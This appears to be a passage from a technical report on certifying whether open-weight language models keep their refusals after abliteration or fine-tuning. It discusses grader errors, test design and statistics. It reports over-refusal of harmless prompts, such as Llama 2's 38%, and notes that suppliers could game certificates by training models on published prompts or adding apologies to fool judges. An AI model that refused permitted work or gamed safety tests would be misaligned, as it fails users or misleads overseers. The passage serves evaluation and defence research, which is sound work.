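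Some of those answers may be as worthless as GPT-4's were in Scots Gaelic, but they still count as failures for a certificate about refusals, because the model did not refuse. A certificate based on an English test should state that it covers only English.

Extending the test to another language takes more than machine translation of the prompts, because someone has to check that the results make sense. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how open-weight models respond to harmful requests in English and in Somali. One of its authors, a native Somali speaker, checked a sample of the automatic labels. A standard that covered twenty languages would need a native speaker to do such checks in each one.

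### Models that take actions

An agent is a model that can act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. The best-known test of how agents respond to harmful requests is AgentHarm, which uses simulated tools so that the agent's actions have no real effects. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes AgentHarm's public test set as 176 samples in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. These are variations on 44 tasks that differ in how much guidance the prompt gives, so the set covers fewer situations than its size suggests. AgentHarm measures how often a model refuses and how much of each harmful task it completes. *When Refusals Fail* reruns the tasks with long filler text added, because an agent may accumulate a lot of text as it works.

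Refusal is harder to define for an agent. A model asked in chat to send a threatening message may reply that it has no access to email, without objecting to the harm. It might send the message once it has access. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts such replies as non-refusals and measures refusal separately in chat and with tools. A laboratory that counted any "I can't" as a refusal would overstate how safe a model is to connect to a company's systems.

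Whether an action is harmful can also depend on a single fact, such as whether the account holder has approved a bank transfer. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests this by changing the fact that determines permission while keeping everything else, including the tools, the same. A model that always refuses the transfer or always makes it fails half of such a test.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

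The same principle applies in chat. XSTest's harmless prompts use alarming words, as in a question about killing weeds, and its unsafe prompts change only a few words to make the request harmful. A model that reacts to the word "kill" can't do well on both sets.

When Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A test with only harmful prompts would not have revealed this. An early Mistral model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

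Much of Llama 2's excessive refusal came from its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Removing it cut full refusals of harmless prompts from 38% to 14%. A certificate therefore has to specify the system prompt as well as the weights, because the next user can change either.

The maximum allowed rate of refusing harmless prompts can't reasonably be zero. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of JailbreakBench's harmless requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about them. An abliterated model would rarely exceed the maximum, since refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models in Young's study. The maximum matters more for models that someone has hardened or repaired, because that training can leave a model refusing most harmless requests.

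Conversations complicate this count too. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates 5,970 conversations in which a user with a legitimate need asks something that looks harmful and then explains, at which point the model should reconsider. Models that refused outright at the first turn gained no lasting safety, because their conversations ended up about as harmful as the others. A test that rewarded only persistent refusal would penalise a model for reconsidering after a user, such as a nurse, explained a legitimate need.

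### Public or secret prompts

Anyone can inspect or prepare for a public set of test prompts. People who want to remove a model's refusals already use public prompts to find edits that work. Of Young's 972 harmful test prompts, 44 exactly or nearly matched one in the public collection that supplied the removal tool's prompts. Without those 44, two of the differences between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant.

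A developer can train a model to refuse the published prompts. Young acknowledges that the newer models may have had safety training on the public prompt sets. A supplier could then pass the test with a model that still answers similar requests that are worded differently.

HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids developers to tune on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. Researchers may comply to protect their reputations, but a supplier whose sales depend on a certificate has more reason to cheat, and a laboratory that receives only the finished weights cannot easily tell whether it has.

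Keeping the test prompts secret makes cheating harder. This is easier with open weights, because a laboratory can download the model and test it on its own machines without the developer ever seeing the prompts. With a closed model, the laboratory would usually have to send the prompts to the developer's servers.

Outsiders can't judge whether a test is any good if its prompts are secret. Souly and colleagues could find the repetition in AdvBench only because its prompts were public. Salmani and Lewis withhold their two prompts and the full conversations to limit misuse, which is understandable, but nobody else can repeat exactly the same test. Governments face the same choice. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber capabilities, whereas Hadley wants subject specialists to write safety tests and publish them.

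An intermediate option is to give vetted researchers access to the prompts. None of the thirteen malicious-code sets that Young and Moody reviewed is shared this way.

Secret prompt sets also become less reliable over time. A supplier that fails, retrains and applies again learns something about the test each time, even if the laboratory reveals only the result. New kinds of misuse also appear that the prompts don't cover. The laboratory can replace the prompts regularly and publish the old ones for scrutiny, but the new set may be easier or harder. To keep certificates from different years comparable, the laboratory would have to run both sets on the same reference models and adjust the required refusal rate.

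## Can automatic graders be trusted on modified models?

Even good prompts are of little use if the grader mislabels the responses. Young's study produced about 72,000 responses to harmful prompts, too many for one researcher to read, so automatic graders labelled them all. Most of the responses came from abliterated models, and researchers have rarely checked how well graders work on such models' output.

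### How graders label a response

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which searches a response for phrases such as "I cannot help". The removal tool that Young used has a list of 33 markers and counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of them. The rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same label to the same text, but it ignores the rest of the response.

WildGuard is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples. It reads the prompt and the response, and labels separately whether the response refuses and whether it is harmful. Its definition of a refusal depends on its training data, so a tester can't easily use a different one.

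A language-model judge is a general chat model that receives written instructions along with each prompt and response it labels. The tester can change the labelling criteria by rewriting the instructions, but the judge's safety training may interfere. For *SORRY-Bench*, a test of refusals with 440 harmful prompts, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason before labelling. The model often reacted to the harmful prompt and declined to give a label.

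### Where the labels go wrong

Abliterated models often keep their cautious phrases. A response may open or end with a warning and still give all the help the user asked for, but a keyword rule counts it as a refusal. Over the full responses of Young's 42 edited models, keyword matching labeled 39.9% as refusals and WildGuard labeled 31.5%. The difference came mainly from disclaimers that appear late in long answers.

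Some language-model judges make the same mistake. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took responses that both people and a judge had labelled harmful, and put a one-sentence refusal in front of the unchanged text. Three judges then reversed between 39% and 88% of their labels, while a trained classifier from HarmBench reversed 0.4%. The judges were small models, so larger ones may do better, and one of the rates rests on only 16 responses. But the added sentence also misled a human annotator twice. A supplier could exploit this by training a model to apologise before it answers.

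Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a response as compliance if it contains substantial help with the harmful request, even if it also includes warnings.

Their rule works less well for garbled text, because it counts every unhelpful response as a refusal, including nonsense. Mistral-7B complied with 67% of their ordinary requests but with none of them when they were written in a simple cipher. Most of the models they tested couldn't follow the encoded requests and often replied with nonsense. Under this rule, a model that could no longer write after being modified would have a residual refusal of 100%. Garbled text should have its own label. Garbled text hardly affected Young's results, where at most 0.6% of any main model's responses were empty, repetitive or unreadable, but fine-tuning can do more damage.

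A length limit causes different errors. Young stopped every response at 512 tokens, and about half of the edited models' responses reached that limit. Keyword matching classified 29.1% of these as refusals, while WildGuard classified 11.4%. For responses that ended on their own, the figures were almost equal, at 51.2% and 52.4%. Longer answers have more room for a stray disclaimer that matches a keyword, which probably explains much of the difference. The limit also cuts off the end of the answer, so a grader can't determine whether a long introduction would have led to instructions or a refusal.

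Deliberately false answers are even harder to grade. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained eight models under a simulated abliteration so that, once someone removes their refusals, they give fluent answers with a critical error. Seven of the models met the study's criteria. After a real abliteration, 51–90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, according to a language-model judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in abliterated models without the defence.

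A refusal grader should label these answers as non-refusals, because the model has stopped refusing. They could still get a high harmfulness score from StrongREJECT, which ignores accuracy. Detecting the error takes expert knowledge, and Russinovich notes that an answer may be wrong even when the judge finds no fatal flaw. A developer could reasonably cite such a defence as protection against misuse, but not as evidence that refusals survive modification.

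### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often check one grader against another, or against people, with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

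Kappa depends on how common refusals are. Suppose two graders agree on 90 of 100 responses. If each labels 50 responses as refusals, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each labels only 10 as refusals, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a 2026 paper on monitoring safety classifiers, a judge matched human labels on 91.9% of responses in one dataset, with a kappa of 0.838, and on 93.0% in another, with a lower kappa of 0.766.

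In Young's main study, kappa between keyword matching on full responses and WildGuard fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on the abliterated ones. The change in refusal rates doesn't explain this drop, because Young's counts imply that raw agreement also fell, from 92% to 72%, and that the labels were more evenly balanced after abliteration.

Averages can hide such disagreement. When the keyword check covered only the first 100 tokens, as in the removal tool's own search, its average across all 42 edited models differed from WildGuard's by half a percentage point. The gap on individual models averaged 7.0 points, but the keyword figure was higher for 24 models and lower for 18, so the differences mostly cancelled out.

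*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in safety labels. Three graders flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses as unsafe, but their pairwise kappa was only 0.47 to 0.66.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Young's second language-model grader, Qwen3Guard, agreed much better with WildGuard, with a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models. This consistency is reassuring, but two graders can make the same mistakes. Young collected no human labels, so the study can't show which was right when WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and the keyword rule disagreed.

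The OLMo results call for caution because the models' developer also made WildGuard, and the models' training data included about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The newer OLMo's advantage after narrow edits was 36.9 points when graded by WildGuard and 32.3 when graded by Qwen3Guard. The newer model is ahead with either grader, though the estimates differ by more than four points.

Automatic graders can share many of their errors, so adding more graders to a panel gives less protection than it seems to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four trained graders with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of jailbreak testing. For some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Graders that were right 51–59% of the time overall were right on only 17–30% of the responses that all the others had mislabelled.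 If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those responses would not have dropped.

### What human labels show

Xie and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of automatic graders with human labels. Six of them labelled 7,040 responses from various chat models as refusal or compliance. They used 2,640 of the labels to train graders and the other 4,400 to test them.

| Grader | Kappa with human labels |
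|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.37 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 0.79 |
| Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the labels | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the labels | 0.84 |

Part of the fine-tuned graders' advantage probably comes from learning this definition of refusal. They also trained on other responses to the same 440 prompts, so they might do worse on new prompts. WildGuard had neither advantage, so its 0.61 may partly reflect a different definition of refusal rather than errors on clear cases. The labels predate all of Young's edited models.

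Other work suggests that clear refusals are easy to recognise. In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), a GPT-4o judge had to decide only whether a model had answered, and it agreed with the majority of three annotators at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.84. *Command A* (2025), a developer's report, describes refusal as much easier to classify than safety, but this refers to refusals of prompts that a model should answer.

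Automatic graders struggle with responses that give partial help. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared automatic labels with one person's labels on 105 responses. The two agreed on 35 of 38 compliant answers and 18 of 21 refusals, but on only 5 of 27 answers the person had labeled safe help. Models that partly refuse after fine-tuning or abliteration will produce more of these cases.

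Agnihotri and colleagues checked their graders on abliterated models, but on a small scale. Two people labelled all 20 systems' responses to ten prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200. GPT-5's refusal counts correlated at 0.98 with the human counts, compared with about 0.75 for a keyword rule. But a high correlation between counts doesn't show that a grader labelled the right responses, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Only 50 of the 200 responses came from abliterated models answering harmful prompts.

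Human graders disagree with each other too. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa on a sample of 80 responses was 0.68 between human annotators and 0.74 between automatic judges and humans. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that its judge matched the majority view of three experts on 90% of responses, while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. A majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge was better than an expert. Because people disagree, a laboratory needs several people to grade each response and a way to settle their disagreements.

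### When the style or source of responses changes

A grader that does well in one test can do badly in another because the responses look different. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of one Llama model's responses to plain harmful prompts and 58% of a Gemma model's, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. Gao measured 90% accuracy for the same classifier on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench.

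Selection partly explains the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for responses that the StrongREJECT grader had already scored as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are the easiest to label, so near-chance accuracy on this sample doesn't show how accurate a grader would be on all of a model's output. The study also didn't test tampered models. It does show that a grader with good average accuracy can still perform very poorly on difficult responses, which modification may make more common.

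Searching for the most harmful result makes this worse. One jailbreak method in the study generated up to 10,000 responses per prompt, so it had many chances to find a harmless response that the grader would label harmful. In one comparison it looked like the most successful method, but it came last once the researchers accounted for false alarms. A search over modifications carries the same risk if the same grader both selects the modification and gives it its final score. Young reduced this risk by using keywords to guide the search and WildGuard to score the results.

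### Correcting a measured refusal rate

If a laboratory knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the result. Let $a$ be the grader's accuracy on real refusals, $b$ its accuracy on real non-refusals and $R$ the true residual refusal. The measured rate $q$ includes the refusals that the grader caught and the non-refusals that it mistook for refusals:

$$q = aR + (1-b)(1-R)$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 90%, and the model really refuses 5% of harmful prompts. The grader catches 4.5 of the 5 refusals per hundred responses and adds 9.5 false ones, so the measured rate is 14%. Rearranging the formula recovers the true figure:

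$$R = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1} = \frac{0.14 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05$$

If the modified model adds more disclaimers to its answers and the grader's accuracy on non-refusals drops to 80%, the measured rate rises to 23.5%. A laboratory that still assumes 90% accuracy will adjust this to only 16.9%, still more than three times the true rate. The table applies the same correction to other cases.

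| True residual refusal | Accuracy on refusals | Accuracy on non-refusals | Measured | After the 90% correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 90% | 80% | 23.5% | 16.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 90% | 80% | 86.5% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

When a model rarely refuses, nearly every response is a non-refusal, so the grader's accuracy on those matters most. The grader's accuracy on refusals becomes the most important factor for a model close to a 95% pass mark. Without correction, a grader that recognises 90% of refusals would give a score of 90% to a model that refused everything, so no model that refuses reliably could pass.

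Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate of successful attacks by the grader's precision (the share of its positive labels that are right). This removes false positives but doesn't add back the attacks the grader missed. Precision also changes with the model, even if the grader's accuracy doesn't. In the 5% example, only 32% of the responses labelled as refusals are refusals, while for an original model that refuses 90% of prompts, the precision is 99%. A tester who applied the original model's 99% to the modified model would lower its measured refusal rate only from 14% to 13.8%.

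### Validating a grader for certification

The standard would first need a written definition of refusal that covers the difficult cases. A sensible definition would count substantial help as compliance, even if the help comes with a warning or contains false information. Garbled and unfinished answers would have their own labels, and the laboratory would set the length limit high enough that few answers were cut off.

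The laboratory would need human labels on responses from the kind of model it certifies. A grader validated only on original models, or only on abliterated ones, may do worse on a model fine-tuned for medical advice. Several people should label each response without knowing which model wrote it. The laboratory should report the grader's accuracy on refusals and non-refusals separately, because neither overall accuracy nor kappa is enough to correct the measured refusal rate for the grader's errors.

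Young proposes that, for each pair of models compared, people label 100 responses on which graders disagree and 50 on which they agree. Labeling the 100 disagreements would measure an error rate near 10% to within about six points. Labeling the 50 agreements would test for shared mistakes, but even if people found none, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. These margins are too wide for a certificate when the true residual refusal rate may be 5%. The laboratory would also have to weight the two groups by how common they are.

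A certificate would usually need more labels. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of refusals, and the laboratory estimates this from 100 human-labelled refusals. For a model that refuses about 95% of the time, the uncertainty in that estimate alone adds about seven percentage points either way to the corrected refusal rate. With 1,000 labelled refusals, it adds about two points. A grader with 97% accuracy would need only about 300 for the same precision.

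*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) flags any test scenario in which average kappa between judges falls below 0.6. A laboratory could use such a threshold as a warning sign, but passing it would show only that the judges agree with each other. The laboratory should also keep a fixed version of the grader, because the owner of a closed model can update it between tests. And a model shouldn't grade its own responses. When Agnihotri and colleagues had models do so, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of their responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 labelled as compliance.

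For a single model, the laboratory could also have people read every response. If two people each read 1,000 responses at a minute per response, they would need about 33 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements. Automatic graders are necessary for a search over thousands of modified models, but a final certification test is small enough for people to grade. They would still need the written definition, and experts would have to judge whether a technical answer that looks harmful would work.

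## Can a test of known modifications support a pass mark?

With good prompts and correct labels, a laboratory can measure how often one modified model refuses. The original model's developer needs more than that, because other people will choose how to modify the model. The laboratory could attack the original model, measure how much refusal remains, and pass the model if the figure is above a set mark. The value of that pass depends largely on the attacks the laboratory didn't try.

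### What a failed attack shows

One permitted modification that lowers residual refusal below the pass mark disproves a claim of tamper resistance, but the claim remains unproven no matter how many attempts to do this fail.

If $S$ is the set of permitted modifications and $S'$ the set that the laboratory tried, then

$$\min_{m \in S'} R(m(M)) \ge \min_{m \in S} R(m(M))$$

A claim of tamper resistance is about how much safety remains after the worst possible modification, but a laboratory measures only the worst result among the modifications it tries. Further attempts can lower that figure but never raise it, so it is an upper bound on the safety that remains in the true worst case. Weak testing leaves this bound high. For example, one of Young's edits left Gemma-4-31B's refusals intact while another nearly eliminated them, so a laboratory that tried only the first would have missed the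 loss. A supplier that can choose its laboratory therefore has a reason to pick one that tests less thoroughly.

### Two claims of durability, tested again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues showed how easily a test can overstate a defence's resistance. They re-examined two defences whose inventors had clearly stated what each should withstand, and mostly kept their own attacks within those limits.

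One defence, RepNoise, trains a model until its internal states on harmful requests resemble random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other was a version of TAR designed to withhold knowledge about biological weapons, not to preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues report that TAR's inventors claimed it withstood up to 5,000 training steps in tests with 28 attacks.

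Repeating the original attacks was enough to undermine both claims. The original RepNoise test used a fixed order of training examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two learning rates from the original test, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The published score fell within the range of the five runs, so it was genuine, but a single run couldn't show how much the results varied.

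In the originally reported results for TAR, two attacks left the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions near the 25% expected from guessing, and a third raised it to about 45%. In five reruns of each attack, the most successful run raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

Other small changes also mattered. Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, keeping the data and settings the same, and the attacks succeeded more consistently. An attack on TAR that sometimes failed worked reliably after a slight change to the training schedule. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had worked by making the first training steps so unstable that they wrecked the model, which a steadier attack avoids.

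The result also depended on how the questions were presented and the answers were read. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the hazardous questions in the standard format. Even before any attack, it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies. TAR's developers then released a second version without this weakness, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary biology questions such as "What is microbiology?"

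Both versions also lost abilities and some of their refusals before anyone attacked them. HEx-PHI, in the last row, is another set of harmful requests.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths problems solved | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
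| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

A developer could therefore earn a certificate for removing hazardous knowledge in a way that resists modification, even if the model refuses less than the original. Knowledge removal and refusal need separate tests.

The main table in the TAR paper averaged the results of all 28 attacks, which also made the defence look stronger. Twenty of the attacks were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. Only two used low-rank adapters, and both broke the safeguard, as the paper's own tests had shown. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which looks like near-total success for the defence. But an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work, so a pass mark for hostile modification has to apply to the worst result.

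RepNoise also failed when the training data contained no harmful material. Fine-tuning on 100 question-and-answer pairs largely restored the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Earlier researchers had chosen or written those pairs for their effect on safeguards, so a typical business dataset might do less damage. The result still counts against assuming that a defence tested on harmful data will also survive benign fine-tuning.

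These case studies cover only two defences, both from 2024, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder. But the weaknesses they found were mostly in the tests, and a laboratory could make the same mistakes with any defence. Qi and colleagues point to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. After a decade of that research, published defences are still regularly broken by slightly adapted attacks.

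### What inventors claim and what outsiders find

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. Defenses claimed to resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. Ordinary safety training and methods for removing knowledge consistently fail within dozens of steps.

The gap between a claim of 10,000 examples and a finding of several hundred steps is smaller than it appears, because each step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, so the two figures could describe the same resistance. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

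The comparison is cleaner for TAR, whose inventors had claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge with attacks of 1,000 steps. The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, as published at a 2025 conference, claims only that the safeguards survive "hundreds of steps". The paper's conclusion describes TAR as the first method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". That wording carefully limits the claim to the attacks evaluated, but a buyer also needs to know about attacks outside that evaluation.

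Outside testers do better partly because they can study a finished defence and design an attack for it. Inventors adjust their defence until it survives the attacks they have, so its success against those attacks is weak evidence that it would survive others. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported in May 2026 that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against simpler edits.

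A tester can't try every combination of attack settings, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which combinations are needed and which are redundant. Five choices for each of six settings make 15,625 combinations. At $2 a run, the price calculated earlier for a fairly long attack, running each combination once would cost about $31,000 for one kind of modification.

### The same attack, run again

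Chance affects abliteration as well as fine-tuning. An automated search for a good edit begins with random trials, so two searches on the same model can settle on different edits. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a new random seed. Residual refusal changed significantly in every case, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. From the ten differences $d_i$, Young estimated the standard deviation of a single run:

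$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2 \times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i^2} \approx 9.2 \text{ points}$$

The 2 appears because each difference contains the variation of two runs. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1 points. In three pairs, the second run also processed fewer prompts at a time because of memory limits, and leaving out those pairs lowers the estimate to 7.2 points. Young searched each of the larger models only once per edit, so applying this estimate to them means assuming they vary as much as the small ones.

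If results vary with the random seed, many differences between models could be due to chance. After the broad edit, the newer small model retained 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but there was no difference with the second. Only five of the 16 comparisons between older and newer large models showed a difference of more than about 26 points, which is twice the standard deviation expected between two independent runs. A pass mark would have the same problem, since two honest laboratories could run the same search on the same model and one could pass it while the other failed it.

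Young recommends that auditors run at least two searches for each model and method, and use at least one narrow and one broad edit. This is a sensible minimum, but the public abliterated models that Young tested show that a careful study can still miss more effective modifications. Four of the eight refused less than the best version Young had made from the same original. For Qwen3.8-27B, the refusal rates were 1.4% for the public version and 14.0% for Young's best. For Olmo-3.1-32B, they were 0.7% and 10.8%, although that model had shown the clearest resistance to narrow edits.

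Luck may explain some of this, because the publishers may have run many searches and uploaded only the best result. With a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the two gaps are only 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations. But the public versions had also moved further from the originals than Young's best versions had, by the whole-answer measure. Young's limit on changes to the first word may have ruled out more thorough edits that did little harm, since the public versions' average ability stayed within one point of the originals'. Either way, as Young acknowledges, the results are ceilings on the safety that remains, because an attacker doesn't have to follow the study's limits.

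Published figures can be hard to reproduce in the other direction too. The publisher of one abliterated Qwen3.8-27B reported no refusals on 100 practice prompts. Young ran the same method twice with the same default settings, and the resulting models refused 59 and 63. Hardware may be part of the reason. When Young rebuilt a selected broad edit on a different processor from the one used in the search, the number of refusals changed by five to nine per hundred. A record of the settings may not be enough to recreate the modified weights, so a laboratory needs to test and keep the weights.

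### Three hundred prompts and ten attempts

A test of tamper resistance involves two kinds of uncertainty, and more prompts reduce only one of them.

Take a single model with fixed weights, and suppose it refuses all of 300 harmful prompts. If it really failed on 1% of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A looser limit of 5% would require only 59 prompts without a failure. If the model fails once, the laboratory needs 473 prompts in total to support the 1% limit.

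This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the certificate covers and that the grader makes no mistakes. Public test sets aren't random samples, and many of their prompts resemble one another, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 independent requests. Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who sends 1,000 harmful requests would get about ten answers.

Now suppose someone modifies the original model repeatedly with one method, and residual refusal varies normally around 40% with Young's standard deviation of 9.2 points. From the attacker's point of view, the best attempt is the one that leaves the least refusal. In a normal distribution, the lowest of ten draws falls on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the attacker can expect

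$$40 - 1.54 \times 9.2 \approx 26\%$$

The next table shows the expected residual refusal of the attacker's best version for different numbers of attempts. The outer columns use the ends of Young's interval for the standard deviation.

| Attempts | Standard deviation 6.4 | Standard deviation 9.2 | Standard deviation 16.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% | 31% |
| 5 | 33% | 29% | 21% |
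| 10 | 30% | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 28% | 23% | 10% |

The normal curve is an approximation, because with the largest standard deviation and 100 attempts it would predict a refusal rate below zero. Young also considered a model in which results vary less near 0% and 100%, but ten pairs of runs were too few to decide between the two models.

Even so, the example shows why a pass mark needs a stated number of attempts. With a mark of 30% and a standard deviation of 9.2 points, a laboratory that modifies the model once has an 86% chance of passing it, but someone who tries ten times has a 77% chance of producing at least one version below the mark.

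Testing more prompts wouldn't close that gap. At 40% residual refusal, a test with 972 prompts has a sampling error of about three points either way, and ten times as many prompts would reduce it to about one. But the 9.2 points describe real differences between modified models, not measurement error. The laboratory could know one version's refusal rate exactly and still not know what the next attempt will produce. Only the variation between runs helps estimate that, and only for repeats of the same method.

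A laboratory might try to apply the 300-prompt calculation to modifications. If it drew 300 modifications at random and none broke the safeguard, it could conclude that fewer than 1% of modifications drawn in the same way would do so. This could work for benign fine-tuning if the laboratory had a good sample of the fine-tuning companies do. Qi and colleagues call benign fine-tuning an average-case safety problem and distinguish it from worst-case security. The sample would also have to be varied, because 20 versions of one attack, as in TAR's test, provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated attacks.

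The same arithmetic gives less assurance against an attacker. If 1% of attempts break the safeguard, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Young's simpler searches cost about $1 each, so 300 would cost around $300. The attacker can also choose attempts deliberately and learn from each failure.

### Could a proof replace the test?

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem of untried attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* sets out what it would require. Let $\tau(a)$ be the number of training steps that attack $a$ needs to restore the unwanted behaviour, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the family of attacks that the guarantee covers. A certified number of steps $B$ must satisfy

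$$B \le \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \tau(a)$$

The bound has to hold for the fastest attack in the family, including any preparation the family allows. Showing that the released model contains no information about the dangerous subject does not establish such a bound. The paper gives a counterexample with a single weight, $a$. The model's input $x$ is either +1 or −1, its output is $ax$, and the dangerous answer is $x$. A developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for every input and contains no information about the answer. The training loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$. One training step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model then answers every input correctly.

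The paper also gives figures for the earlier objection that rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs can speed up or slow down later training. After 293 steps of training on hazardous biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. The filtered model reached 69.3% when its weights were rewritten before this training. A different rewrite slowed the unfiltered model, which then took a median of 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 150 for the filtered one.

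On questions held back from training, the rewritten filtered model's score rose from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the ordinary unfiltered model's 60.0%. The attack also ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used, so it can't establish that filtering gives no lasting protection. But it does show that the number of steps one attack needs is a poor basis for a guarantee.

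Another approach is to study how quickly training can reduce the error on harmful examples. Earlier researchers tried to slow that training by shaping the error to be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out a gap in the argument. The standard theorem gives an upper limit on the error that remains after a given number of steps. If that limit falls slowly, the attacker isn't guaranteed quick success but may still achieve it, so a defender needs a lower limit on the error.

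Nguyen and colleagues' theorem assumes plain gradient descent, a restricted range of learning rates, and an error surface that curves upward in every direction. The error surfaces of large language models don't generally have that shape, and an attacker can use another training algorithm. The theorem may help developers design better defences, but it can't certify a language model against whatever an attacker chooses to do.

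### Why a pass ages

A laboratory can test only with the methods that exist at the time. Olmo-3.1-32B came out in December 2025, after researchers had published the narrow edits that Young later used. Those edits leave the model refusing at least 41.7% of harmful prompts, so a laboratory that relied on them could have passed it at a mark of 40%. The broad edit, published in 2026, reduces the figure to 10.8%. The public version refuses 0.7%. The original model would now fail the test, although its weights have not changed since release.

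Attacks discovered later can lower the worst known result but not raise it, since the old attacks still work on the released weights. They can also reverse a comparison between two models if a new attack works much better on one than on the other.

Attacks can become easier even when the methods stay the same. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an attacker has an AI model to help with the engineering, a safeguard does little more than increase the effort needed to break it. If so, a modification budget that matches what a skilled team can do in one year may match what a single amateur can do a few years later. A budget stated in processor-hours would not reflect this change, because the saving is in human skill and time.

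A result for one modified model with fixed weights is less likely to become outdated. New ways of editing weights don't affect it, because anyone who applies them creates a different model with a different hash. New jailbreaks and new kinds of misuse can still make the test prompts outdated, but the laboratory can write new prompts and test the same weights again.

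## What do standards and laws require today?

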